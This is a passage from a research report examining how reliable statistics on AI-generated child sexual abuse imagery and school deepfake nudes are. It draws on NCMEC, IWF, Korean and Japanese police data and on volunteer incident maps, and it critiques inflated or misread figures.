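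Companies could use the box for at most three months in 2023, so that year's 4,700 reports are a poor base for measuring growth. Coffren (2025), testifying to the US Senate for NCMEC, nevertheless cited a rise of 1,325% from 2023 to 2024.

The 2024 figure may also include 30,744 items that Amazon reported that year from checking the data for its language models and from hosting other models. If those reports carried the AI label, they made up almost half of the 67,000. The remaining 36,000 or so would be about 670% more than the 2023 figure, half the increase the Senate heard. NCMEC hasn't published a breakdown for 2024, so this is only a possibility.

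### What was in the 1.5 million

NCMEC first published a breakdown of the 2025 total on 31 March 2026 and later revised it. The table compares the March version with the one on NCMEC's website in August.

| What the report concerned | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data, with no actionable information | 1.1 million | left out |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | over 12,000 | over 12,000 |
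| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | over 30,000 | over 30,000 |
| Users using AI to "engage or alter" a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | over 133,000 | over 200,000 |
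| Total | 1.5 million | over 400,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the rows in the March figures sum to about 330,000 instead of the expected 400,000. The August version closes the gap by adding about 70,000 reports to the row for reports in which the role of AI is unknown, which now holds half the total.

Only about 7,000 reports, fewer than 2% of the revised total, definitely concerned people who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's annual report gives a figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it. That figure is the sum of the three rows about users, and four-fifths of it comes from the row with no text prompts. Someone who uploads an abuse photograph to an AI tool has very probably committed a crime, and may be trying to make new images of the child in it. But without the prompt, it is hard to know what the person wanted from the tool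 or whether it produced a new image.

None of the rows separately counts deepfake nudes of children the offender knows. A boy who puts a classmate's holiday photo through a nudify tool hasn't uploaded any CSAM, so a scanner that looks for known abuse images would not flag the photo. The case would reach the CyberTipline only if the tool's operator checked the tool's output, another platform found the resulting image, or somebody reported it. NCMEC says it is tracking such cases but gives no number.

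### How the misreading spread

In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the newspaper added a correction a day later, explaining that the reports covered attempts to create material as well as finished material. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports, because 380,000 came from Amazon and involved neither AI-generated material nor attempts to create it.

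A couple of months after the article, NCMEC published a blog post about the "alarming increase" without a breakdown. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the New York Times as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated.

In late January 2026, two Bloomberg reporters found out what Amazon had been reporting. Their article also ran in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Before training its models, Amazon had scanned data from outside sources, mostly the public web, and compared each file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with a database of known abuse images. Software can also accept near matches to catch cropped or resized copies, but a looser threshold also matches more innocent pictures. Amazon said it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives.

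Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with the reports. They didn't include the file or its hash, and Amazon said it had no details about the material's source that could help investigators.

Pfefferkorn published her letter to NCMEC on the same day. She argued that a form with one ambiguous box had misled the public, lawmakers and researchers about the problem for six months. She asked for separate options to show how AI was involved in each report. She also blamed Amazon, which could have explained its reports in a few sentences.

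The first corrections also contained a mistake. Pfefferkorn's letter and Techdirt's article both described the 380,000 as known abuse images of real victims. Both noted that some might be false matches, but nearly all of them were. Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 of the year's reports from its training data and found that 4,376 (0.4%) were CSAM. It withdrew the other 1,093,671 and gave the same figures in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley.

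About 99.6% of the items Amazon's scanner flagged as CSAM were not CSAM. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800. CSAM was far rarer than that, so false flags outnumbered correct ones by about 250 to one. False positives make survey results unreliable in the same way when few respondents are victims. Unlike with a survey, though, a person could check each item the scanner flagged.

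McNulty told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn concluded, too optimistically, that there had never been a massive increase and that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very rare. Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown showed about 400,000 AI-related reports from sources other than Amazon. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, the subject of the article, but even in that category NCMEC counted over 12,000.

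Reports increased about sixfold from 2024 to 2025 on NCMEC's revised total, but the figures can't show how much of the increase came from more abuse. Some AI companies may have begun scanning or reporting user uploads, and some existing services may have marked reports as involving generative AI more often.

### What NCMEC has changed

NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn within a day. It said it was early in a multi-year project to modernise its reporting systems, which would allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It also said that even a better form would depend on what companies chose to put in it. NCMEC has apparently not replaced the single box yet.

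So far, NCMEC has changed what it publishes. Besides the breakdown and the smaller total, it has named the companies whose reports most often lacked enough information to work out where an offence took place, including Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon created for these scans. NCMEC says that account's reports improved considerably in early 2026, and Amazon says it has changed its detection to reduce false positives.

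The annual report, from May 2026, still gives 1.5 million, so both totals are in circulation. Even using the smaller one, Childlight, a research institute on child safety, calculated a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Childlight warns that reporting practices can make it look as if there has been a surge, and recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children and mixtures of the two. Separate categories would help measure deepfake nudes, because NCMEC could count images of identifiable children on their own.

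Better labelling will itself raise the numbers. Up to the end of 2025, companies had labelled fewer than a tenth as many files as NCMEC's staff. In August 2026 Google announced a system to identify and tag AI-generated CSAM (Brooks, 2026, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*). If other companies follow, the number of files companies label could rise more than tenfold just from catching up with NCMEC's staff.

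### The Internet Watch Foundation's numbers

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. It takes reports from the public, companies and police, and its analysts also search for material. People look at the images and decide whether they are illegal, so its figures don't have the CyberTipline's checkbox problem, though they have other problems.

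IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before, which the IWF describes as an increase of 26,385%. The calculation is correct:

(3,443 − 13) ÷ 13 = 263.85, or 26,385%

But the percentage increase depends almost entirely on the 2024 count of 13 videos. If analysts had found one more video that year, the increase would have been 24,493%. If they had found 26 in total, it would have been about 13,100%. Changes to the 2025 count matter much less. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gave the rise as 26,362%, based on the 3,440 videos counted by January, and three more videos added only 23 percentage points. The jump from 13 to more than 3,000 is important because it means that offenders could suddenly make realistic video,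 but expressing it as a percentage only makes it sound larger.

The IWF's other measures for the same year give very different impressions.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-generated images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI-generated still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

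The figures for reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the 14% comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The two approximate figures for 2024 are calculated from the 14%. The IWF had more reports and far more videos in 2025, but about a third fewer still images, so a single row of the table could make the problem appear to be growing rapidly or shrinking, depending on the row chosen.

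This is partly because reports differ in size. If all the items came from the reports in the table, the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. One large collection can therefore change a year's total. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 figure as 4,512. The IWF's annual data put it at 4,586, which would make the increase 38%. More importantly, 2025 was a low year for still images. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be almost three times that of 2025 but only about 80% above that of 2024.

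### What decides whether the IWF counts an image

IWF analysts see a good deal of what offenders post on websites and forums but little of what teenagers send one another in private chats. The children in the images reflect this. In 2025, 97% of the AI-generated images showed girls, and the most common age group was 7 to 10 (44%). Victims in the school cases reported by journalists are usually older. The IWF thinks younger children may be easier for image generators to depict, in which case the ages partly reflect the software rather than offenders' choices. Either way, the IWF's total is a poor measure of how many secondary school pupils have had a deepfake nude made of them.

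Hotline counts also depend on the law. In the UK, a realistic AI-generated image counts as a photograph, and the IWF's figure of 4,586 covers only images of this kind. Cartoons and other unrealistic images are also illegal, but under different rules, and the IWF separately recorded 81 of these made with AI. Some EU countries don't yet outlaw AI-generated CSAM, so a hotline there could record less from the same website.

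The analysts' hardest problem is recognising AI-generated images. They used to look for an overly polished appearance, but the IWF found in 2025 that this no longer worked, because many AI-generated images are now as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. Analysts can identify some AI-generated images only because they know the child from earlier abuse images and know that the scene never took place. They can't do this for a child they have never seen.

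The IWF recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025 and did not count about 444,700 of them as AI-generated. If analysts missed AI in 1% of those, the real number of AI-generated images would be nearly twice the published one. Such mistakes may have contributed to the fall in still images in 2025, though offenders may also have moved to video. As AI images become more realistic, the IWF's count could fall while the amount of material rises.

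### Children who report their own images

The IWF also runs Report Remove with Childline, a British counselling service for children. Anyone under 18 in the UK can use it to report a nude or sexual image of themselves. If the image is illegal, the IWF tries to get it removed, or to block it before anyone posts it. These reports cover abuse much closer to what the youth surveys ask about, because each one comes from the person in the picture.

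Since 2025, children using Report Remove have been able to say that they think an image is fake. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026 included at least one such image. Analysts confirmed that the images in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports met the legal threshold for CSAM. Report Remove received 1,894 submissions in 2025, according to CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025*, so about one in five involved a suspected fake.

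These reports are a better sign of rising harm to British children than the IWF's image count, but they have weaknesses. "Faked" covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Analysts check whether the image is illegal, but the child chooses the label. A child may not realise that a picture is fake if it closely resembles one they once took, and a child who is ashamed of having sent a real picture has a reason to call it fake. The "faked" option was also new in 2025, so some of the increase may come from more children noticing it, and submissions to the whole service had already grown by 66% that year. A child can also report more than once.

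Children who use a service like this aren't typical of all victims. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* states that 95% of sextortion reports to Report Remove involve boys, whereas nearly all the AI-generated images that analysts find online show girls. The 95% covers blackmail with real pictures as well as fakes, so it doesn't show what share of the fakes depict boys. But the figure makes it more plausible that some of the boys who told Thorn about deepfake nudes were blackmailed without their classmates knowing.

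NCMEC's similar service, Take It Down, received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. That is far more than Report Remove received, but the total includes both real and fake material. NCMEC gets only a hash of each file, not the file itself, so its staff can't separate the two.

### Leads, workload and warnings

Tiplines exist to help police find offenders and children, and their statistics are most informative about that work. In 2025 NCMEC referred more than 18.8 million reports to law enforcement with enough information to act on, and marked more than 53,000 as urgent. It also labelled 14.6 million files. These figures are useful for deciding how many analysts NCMEC needs, as are the 200,000 AI-related reports that contain too little information to interpret. Amazon's withdrawn reports are also relevant to staffing, since NCMEC received them whether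 or not they contained any CSAM.

Tiplines are also good at detecting new kinds of abuse. Researchers have to think of a form of abuse before they can ask about it in a survey, but a single report can alert a hotline to one nobody expected. The 13 videos the IWF recorded in 2024 were an early sign of the thousands that followed, and its analysts have since found AI-generated abuse images on chatbot services. NCMEC's report of fabricated images in sextortion cases is similarly useful, even without a reliable total.

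Report counts don't show how many victims there are, because nobody knows what share of cases are reported or how many reports each case produces. NCMEC's only published count of children in AI cases is about 275 identified victims. This is a minimum, since it includes only children whom investigators could identify. A girl whose classmates share a fake image of her in a private chat would be counted only if someone reported it and an investigator identified her.

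## Police and school records

Police and schools handle cases individually and usually know the victim's identity and age, so their records should come closer than tipline reports to a count of affected children. But these records include only cases that someone reported or police discovered, and few countries mark which cases involved AI. South Korea has probably published more official figures on deepfake nudes than any other country.

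### Korea's official counts

In 2020 Korea created a separate crime of editing a person's image or voice into sexual material against their will. Korean law calls the result a "false video", which covers crude cut-and-paste work as well as AI. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a women's and family foundation in Gyeonggi Province, compiles figures from several agencies. It cites a study of 124 early judgments in which clumsy fakes outnumbered sophisticated ones, so the older figures don't count only AI cases.

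The table combines their figures with three other series. Victims' ages come from The Star's *Six in 10 victims of deepfake sexual crimes are minors* (2024), police decisions from NRC (a Korean government research council), and the media regulator's totals from The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

| What the agency counted | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
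|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences under the false-video law | 259 | 170 | 168 | 550 |
| Reports of deepfake sex crimes to police | 156 | 160 | 180 | 964 (to October) |
| Police decisions on false-video cases | 229 | 160 | 144 | – |
| Teenage victims in cases reported to police | 53 | 81 | 181 | – |
| Deepfake cases at the state victim support centre | 176 | 212 | 423 | 1,384 |
| Deepfake sex videos sent to the regulator | 1,913 | 3,574 | 7,187 | 23,109 |

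Between 2021 and 2023, recorded offences fell by a third while the number of teenage victims more than tripled. Both trends could be real, because police can file a deepfake nude of a minor under the law on child sexual exploitation material rather than as a false video. Some cases may therefore have moved out of the false-video category as victims got younger. One report can also name several victims. In 2023, police recorded 181 teenage victims and 180 reports about victims of any age.

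Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, reports a tenfold rise in police cases, from 52 in 2022 to 548 in 2024. The table has nearly the same figure for 2024 (550) but a higher one for 2022 (170), which makes the rise about threefold.

Some published totals cover a different period from the one stated. The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024) gave the figure of 964 reports in October 2024. 백 and 박 treat it as the total for all of 2024 and calculate a rise of 436% over 2023, which compares about ten months with twelve. 백 and 박 also report that the state support centre helped 1,807 deepfake victims in 2024. That number is the sum of the centre's deepfake cases for 2023 (423) and 2024 (1,384), so it probably covers both years.

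*Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that 3,052 victims aged 19 or under sought help from the same centre in 2025, compared with 111 in 2018. The centre only opened in 2018, so part of the rise must come from victims learning that it exists. The total also covers every kind of digital sex crime, and in 2024 deepfakes made up about 13% of the centre's cases involving children and teenagers.

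### How many suspects are teenagers

In Korea's 2024 figures, about four in five deepfake suspects were teenagers. The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024) reports 80% for arrests up to late September, and Yoon's figures (251 of 318 suspects) give 79%. Moon's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) reports nearly 62% for the year from November 2024, apparently for deepfake suspects alone.

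Reports about deepfakes also give a lower figure, 47.6%, which is the share of teenagers among all 3,557 people whom police arrested for online sexual crimes that year, including those who secretly filmed people. That percentage doesn't quite match the count in Jung (2026), *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, which gives 1,761 teenagers, or 49.5% of the 3,557. Figures for the next crackdown are also inconsistent. In NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026), the age groups add up to 1,541 people, although police announced 1,506 arrests. Police may have counted some suspects twice.

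These percentages describe only the people police caught, and teenagers probably make up a larger share of them than of all offenders. A boy who makes a fake of a classmate and shows it to his friends is easier to identify than an adult stranger on a foreign messaging app. Foreign platforms answered only 58% of data requests from Korean police.

Court records have the opposite bias. 백 and 박 cite a study of 152 judgments in which teenagers made up only about 16% of offenders, presumably because most go through the juvenile system, which doesn't publish judgments in the same way. Seoul Shinmun's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) describes eight boys at one middle school who made and shared fakes of ten girls. Police sent the four boys aged 14 or over to prosecutors and the four younger ones to a juvenile court, so a count of prosecutions would include only half of them.

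### Before and after the 2024 crackdown

In August 2024 the Korean public learned of Telegram chat rooms whose members shared fake sexual images of people they knew, and volunteers circulated a list of affected schools. Police began a special crackdown on 28 August. The Korea Times reported 812 complaints by late September, 367 of them since the crackdown began. Daum's *Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes; 80% teens* (2024) reports 921 by 14 October, 476 of them since the crackdown began. Both sets of figures imply 445 complaints before the crackdown, which can be used to calculate daily rates.

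| Period | Cases reported | Days | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January – 27 August 2024 | 445 | 240 | 1.9 |
| 28 August – 25 September 2024 | 367 | 29 | 12.7 |
| 26 September – 14 October 2024 | 109 | 19 | 5.7 |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | 1,827 | 365 | 5.0 |

Reports rose to nearly seven times their earlier rate within a month, then fell by more than half in the next three weeks. Offenders can't have changed their behaviour that quickly, so much of the rise must have come from victims who already knew about an image and now thought the police would act, or who went looking for one after seeing the news. Police count a report when they receive it, so an image made in 2023 but reported in September 2024 would have added to that month's total.

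Publicity also prompts reports from people who fear that an image of them exists but have no evidence of one. Gyeonggi Province's response team took 133 reports between 26 August and 27 September 2024, while the province's support centre recorded only 95 victims of sexual fakes and stolen photos for the whole year. The two offices may count differently, but some of the 133 reports presumably came from people who never found an image.

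After the panic, reports settled at about 2.7 times the level before the crackdown. This is harder to explain by publicity alone, and abuse may well have increased. But the law and police methods had also changed. Until October 2024, making a false video was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it, and courts interpreted that condition strictly. Parliament then removed the condition and also made it a crime to possess or watch such material, so police could now open a case against a boy who kept a fake of an adult student on his phone. Police have also widened their undercover work, with 377 investigations in the six months from November 2025, which can increase the number of cases even if no more victims come forward.

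Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports that 1,553 of that year's 1,827 cases fell under the false-video law. Police reached the higher total by adding deepfakes filed as child exploitation material. The more widely quoted figure of 1,553 therefore leaves out about 274 cases, which are the ones most certain to involve minors.

Police figures and the regulator's figures have since moved in opposite directions. Police reported fewer deepfake crimes in the six months from mid-November 2025 than in the same period a year earlier, when the previous year's publicity was still fresh. The regulator received 15,808 deepfake sex videos in 2025, down from 23,109 the year before, but then received 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace the 2026 total would be about 26,000, the highest yet. The regulator's figures have no age breakdown,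 and they count videos, so one fake can be counted many times if users post it repeatedly. They may also include many fakes of celebrities, who made up about a quarter of the victims in the study of 152 judgments.

A single offender can also distort the counts. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that investigators accuse a Seoul police officer of making, over more than two years, more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew. One suspect, and perhaps one case, could add dozens of victims to a support centre's total in the month police contact them. In a small country or a single province, such an arrest could look like a sharp rise in abuse.

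### What Korean schools reported

Korea's Education Ministry collected reports from schools during the same panic. Between January and 6 September 2024, schools reported 434 cases with 617 victims, of whom 588 were pupils, 27 were teachers and two were other staff. Korea has about five million school pupils, so roughly one in 8,700, or 0.01%, was reported as a victim.

The number is a minimum because it covers only eight months and only cases that reached a school, and because the collection ended nine days after the crackdown began, while reports were still surging. On the other hand, pupils were unusually alert. In a ministry survey published that December, 97% of participating pupils knew about the school deepfake cases, and 75% felt anxious about them. A count made in these conditions is not a sound baseline for later, calmer years.

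Schools or the ministry referred 350 of the 434 cases for investigation. Some families in the other 84 cases will have gone to the police themselves, but up to a fifth of the cases known to schools may have had no police record at that point.

### Japan's count of victims under 18

Japan's police count cases in which someone used generative AI or similar tools to make sexual images of a child. The National Police Agency's *令和７年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について* (2026) lists 110 cases for 2024 and 114 for 2025. The count includes requests for advice as well as crimes, and covers victims who were under 20 when they came to the police.

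In 2025, 66 of the 114 victims were in middle school, 32 in high school and six in primary school. The person responsible went to the same school in 65 cases, was an adult the child knew in seven, and was someone the child had met online in ten. The police didn't know who was responsible in another 28 cases, which may include many strangers.

Police confirmed the use of generative AI in 24 cases and of an ordinary editing app in two. In the other 88, they suspected AI or a similar tool based on the image or on what people told them, but could not establish which tool was used. An agency that counted only confirmed AI cases might have published a national total of 24.

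Japan has no separate offence for these images. Police used general laws, such as those on defamation and distributing obscene material, or issued warnings. Without the special survey, the cases would have been indistinguishable from others in those categories. A new law can also move cases between categories. The same document reports that child pornography victims fell from 1,444 in 2023 to 1,265 in 2024. But Japan introduced a voyeurism offence in July 2023, and since then police have counted victims of both crimes only under the new one. The National Police Agency therefore doesn't treat the lower number as an improvement.

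Tuoi Tre News' *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026) reports that AI deepfake cases more than doubled in the first half of 2026. OECD's *Japan Sees Surge in AI-Generated Sexual Deepfake Images Targeting Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry, gives the number as 123 but dates it to the first half of 2024. That date must be wrong, because police counted only 110 cases in all of 2024. With the correct date, Japan had more cases in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase is large, but Korea's experience is a reason to check whether publicity or a change in recording preceded it.

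Ziegler (2026), in *Tausende Schüler in Japan werden Opfer sexualisierten Mobbings*, reports that Japan's education ministry counted 8,158 cases of sexualised bullying in school records for the 2025 fiscal year, the first time it had counted them separately. That is about 70 times the police total for AI images. The ministry's figure covers all kinds of sexual harassment, so the difference doesn't show how many deepfake cases the police missed.

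### Countries without a separate category

Britain, Australia and the United States don't appear to publish a national police count comparable to Korea's, mainly because their CSAM laws already cover fakes. In England and Wales, one offence covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children, and "making" an image includes downloading it. Police statistics can therefore record a pupil who nudifies a classmate's photo under the same offence as a man who downloads real abuse images.

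Newer deepfake laws are of limited help in counting cases involving minors, because several of them protect only adults. Australia's federal offence of sharing deepfake sexual material, passed in 2024, applies to images of people aged 18 or over, as does the British offence of creating such images, passed in 2025. Fakes of children remain under the older child abuse laws. As a result, police could count cases involving 18-year-old pupils more easily than those involving 17-year-olds.

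Many US states have passed deepfake laws, but the FBI's national crime database has a single code for "pornography/obscene material". The closest it has to a field for AI is one for whether the offender used a computer. Investigators could find AI cases by searching officers' written notes, but that would take a lot of work and would miss cases where the officer hadn't mentioned AI.

### From recorded cases to real ones

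If researchers knew the reporting fraction, the share of real cases that reach an official body, they could work back from the records:

estimated cases = recorded cases ÷ reporting fraction

The table applies two candidate figures to Japan's 2025 count: UNICEF's fewer than 1% for technology-facilitated abuse and Thorn's 21% for deepfake nudes.

| Assumed reporting fraction | Estimate from all 114 cases | Estimate from the 24 with confirmed AI |
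|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 540 | about 110 |
| 1% | 11,400 | 2,400 |
| 0.5% | 22,800 | 4,800 |

The largest estimate is about 200 times the smallest, although all six start from the same police document. Because the fraction is so small, a slight error in it changes the estimate a lot. Using 0.5% instead of 1%, for example, doubles the estimate. UNICEF's result is also only an upper limit. "Fewer than 1%" could mean 0.9% or 0.2%, and 0.2% would give 57,000 cases in Japan. Even in surveys this large, the fraction is probably based on a few dozen reports to an official body.

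UNICEF's fraction also leaves out deepfake nudes. About 15 million of the estimated 20 million affected children had received or seen unwanted sexual content, which few children would take to the police. The countries listed in UNICEF's announcement are mostly lower- and middle-income, and more than half of the surveys date from before nudify tools were easy to get. In a richer country with a well-known police service, the fraction of victims who report fake nudes at school could be many times higher, or it could be lower if many victims never discover the fakes. UNICEF's fraction also includes reports to helplines and social workers, so dividing a police count by it makes the estimate too low.

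The share of victims who report also changes over time. If the number of new victims in Korea was steady through 2024, the share who went to the police must have risen about sevenfold in September. Applying July's correct share to September's reports would then have given about seven times the true number of victims. The most common reason children gave UNICEF for telling nobody was not knowing where to go or whom to tell (25% of cases). A campaign that gave every pupil a phone number could therefore raise the number of reports considerably, which would be a sign that the campaign had worked.

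### Why cases stay inside schools

Many cases reach a school first, and what happens there decides whether the police record them. A head teacher may not report a case, to spare the victim police interviews and a 13-year-old boy a criminal investigation, or out of concern for the school's reputation. The victim's family may also prefer not to go to the police if the boy deletes the image and apologises.

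Pupils also have reasons not to tell their school. 백 and 박 describe how some staff in Korean schools made matters worse for victims of digital sex crimes by blaming the victim, playing the case down, failing to separate her from the offender, or looking at the images unnecessarily to "check" them. A girl who has seen this happen to a friend may well not report her own case, which would then be missing from both school and police records.

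Countries differ in how far they let schools handle these cases alone. Korean law requires school heads and staff to report sexual offences against minors to investigators as soon as they learn of them through their work. Japanese schools must work with the police when bullying amounts to a crime, and must call them immediately if a pupil is at risk of serious harm. In England, government-backed advice tells schools to involve the police or social services at once if an adult took part, there was coercion or a child is under 13, but lets them handle some other cases themselves.

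Every American state requires teachers to report suspected child abuse. However, many states define abuse as something a parent or caregiver does, so teachers may not have to report a fake nude made by a classmate. Federal law on sex discrimination requires schools that receive federal money to respond to sexual harassment they know about, but not to call the police. A school can therefore handle a case lawfully and thoroughly without the case appearing in crime statistics.

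## Incident lists kept by journalists and volunteers

A case that police never record can become public if a parent talks to a reporter or a pupil posts about it online. Journalists and volunteers have gathered such cases into lists and maps. These usually give the location of each incident, which official statistics rarely do. How reliable they are depends on how entries get added and whether anyone checks them.

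### The Korean school list

The lists behind Korea's 2024 panic began with messages on Telegram. In late August, the journalist Ko Narin reported in the newspaper Hankyoreh that she had found dozens of Telegram groups whose members uploaded photos of women they knew and used software to turn them into fake nudes. *Inside the deepfake porn crisis engulfing Korean schools* (2024), a BBC report carried by The Star, describes groups for particular high schools and middle schools, including one with more than 2,000 members. Activists then began searching Telegram themselves.

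Members of these groups often posted a victim's personal details along with her photo, and volunteers recorded any school named in these posts. Asia Business Daily's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads* reports that by 26 August an account on X had listed 222 schools this way: 160 high schools, 61 middle schools and one elementary school. People also submitted school names to a Telegram room for reporting cases. The room's list had about 300 schools and universities when X users copied it, according to Daum News' *Police investigate deepfake porn at schools nationwide*. The Korea Times (2024) reported that one post of the list had more than 570,000 retweets by that Monday.

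That same Monday, 26 August, a middle school pupil put the school names on a map. He had heard that about five pupils at his own school were victims, and he knew one of them. He made the map in two hours, modelling it on maps of COVID-19 cases, and added schools from emails and social media messages. Within days it showed more than 500 schools and universities and had received over three million visits. The Korea Times' *Deepfake map made by middle school student goes viral nationwide* (2024) reports that he couldn't confirm the tips. He said in Asia Business Daily's *A 3rd Year Middle School Boy Created a 'Deepfake Map' Alone* that pupils who don't use social media may not know about a case at their own school, so asking around there would not have settled whether a tip was true.

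An entry on the map could therefore mean that someone had made fakes of 20 pupils there, that a group member had posted one girl's photo and asked for a fake, or that a stranger had passed on a rumour. Perryer (2024), in the fact-check *Deepfake deluge enrages South Korea*, concluded that nobody could verify the map, which had gone offline by then. She contrasted it with the 196 schools that she said had reported cases to the Education Ministry, but that figure counted people (186 pupils and ten teachers), not schools.

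No agency appears to have reviewed each of the 500 entries. The ministry's count reached 504 reports and 833 victims by 27 September, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Reports 504 Cumulative Deepfake Complaints... 833 Victims*. The similar totals are a coincidence, since the ministry counted reports, several of which could come from one school, while the map listed places, including universities.

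A survey by the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union gives some idea of how many such tips rest on an image that someone has seen. The union received 2,492 reports in two days and identified 517 victims among them. Asia Business Daily's *Jeon-gyo-jo, 517 Victims of 'School Deepfake'... Relevant Ministries Take Emergency Measures* gives the larger number in its headline but reports that only 29 of the 517, about 6%, had directly confirmed that someone had made a fake from their photos. The other 488 had experienced related threats or harm at second hand. Some of them may well have been victims of fakes too, since the Telegram rooms were closing quickly and a person could appear in a fake without ever finding it.

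The lists also did harm. The union found that after school names leaked, people contacted pupils and staff there with new threats, demanding photos, personal information and money. Some X users also circulated lists of suspected offenders. 우 (2024), in *Gov't, public and parents on alert as deepfake sex crimes rise*, quotes a mother of two who received threatening messages because someone had wrongly linked her Instagram account to the abuse. A company that removes personal information from the internet usually got one or two deepfake enquiries a week, but one week it got more than 30. At first most callers were parents of victims, but later some were offenders who feared exposure.

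Still, the lists helped make the abuse a national issue within days. Seoul's police and education office sent an alert to 780,000 parents, and the president ordered the crackdown that began on 28 August. The government later announced tougher sentences, more undercover policing and new rules for social media companies. ABC News' *South Korea fights deepfake porn with tougher punishment and regulation* traces the public alarm to the "unconfirmed lists" of schools. The effect of the lists is hard to separate from that of Ko's article, or of the police investigation, opened on 20 August, into a chat room about Inha University students.

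The publicity also brought in reports that officials could check. The ministry's count of victims rose from 196 to 617 in about two weeks. In Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Reports 617 Victims of 'School Deepfake'*, an official attributes the increase to schools' guidance on reporting and to victims realising they had to report to get help deleting the images.

### Encode's map of the United States

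Encode, an American group that campaigns on AI policy through student chapters, copied the Korean idea. Its map combines incidents from the news with reports that victims submit anonymously (He and Billen, *Digital Exploitation*, 2025). The form asks only for basic details about the place and the people involved. Encode knew of fewer than twenty cases documented by news outlets and wanted to show those that journalists had missed.

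Anonymity protects victims, but nobody can ask them follow-up questions, rule out pranks or tell whether two reports describe the same incident. Encode's map marks news incidents and anonymous reports separately, so readers can at least count each kind.

Encode's *Child Deepfake Incident Map* credits the Korean effort with discovering and documenting "500+ cases of abuse". The Korean number was a count of schools and universities that people had named, and most of the names were never checked. This error is easy to make because a map can mark court cases and rumours with the same pin.

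### Lists built from news reports

WIRED's April 2026 figure of almost 90 affected schools comes from a map it made with Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Indicator counts 88 instances in 28 countries, with more than 640 children affected. The entries come from press reports with specific details, mostly in English, and the map links to these reports so readers can check them. Indicator left out university students, teachers, local officials and minors targeted outside school to keep the cases comparable. It asks readers to send in cases it has missed.

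*ИИ стал новым школьным оружием. 71% дипфейков связаны с сексуальным контентом* (Antipov, 2026) describes a later count of a different set of incidents, made by the technology news site Cybernews. Cybernews searched a database of published deepfake incidents kept by Resemble AI, which sells voice-generation and deepfake-detection software, and picked out by hand those at schools, colleges and universities. After it checked them and removed duplicates, 83 incidents since the start of 2025 remained, of which 71%, or about 59, were sexual.

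| List | Where entries come from | What an entry is | Number of entries | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean map, August 2024 | Emails and social media messages | A school or university that someone named | Over 500 | The maker couldn't confirm the tips |
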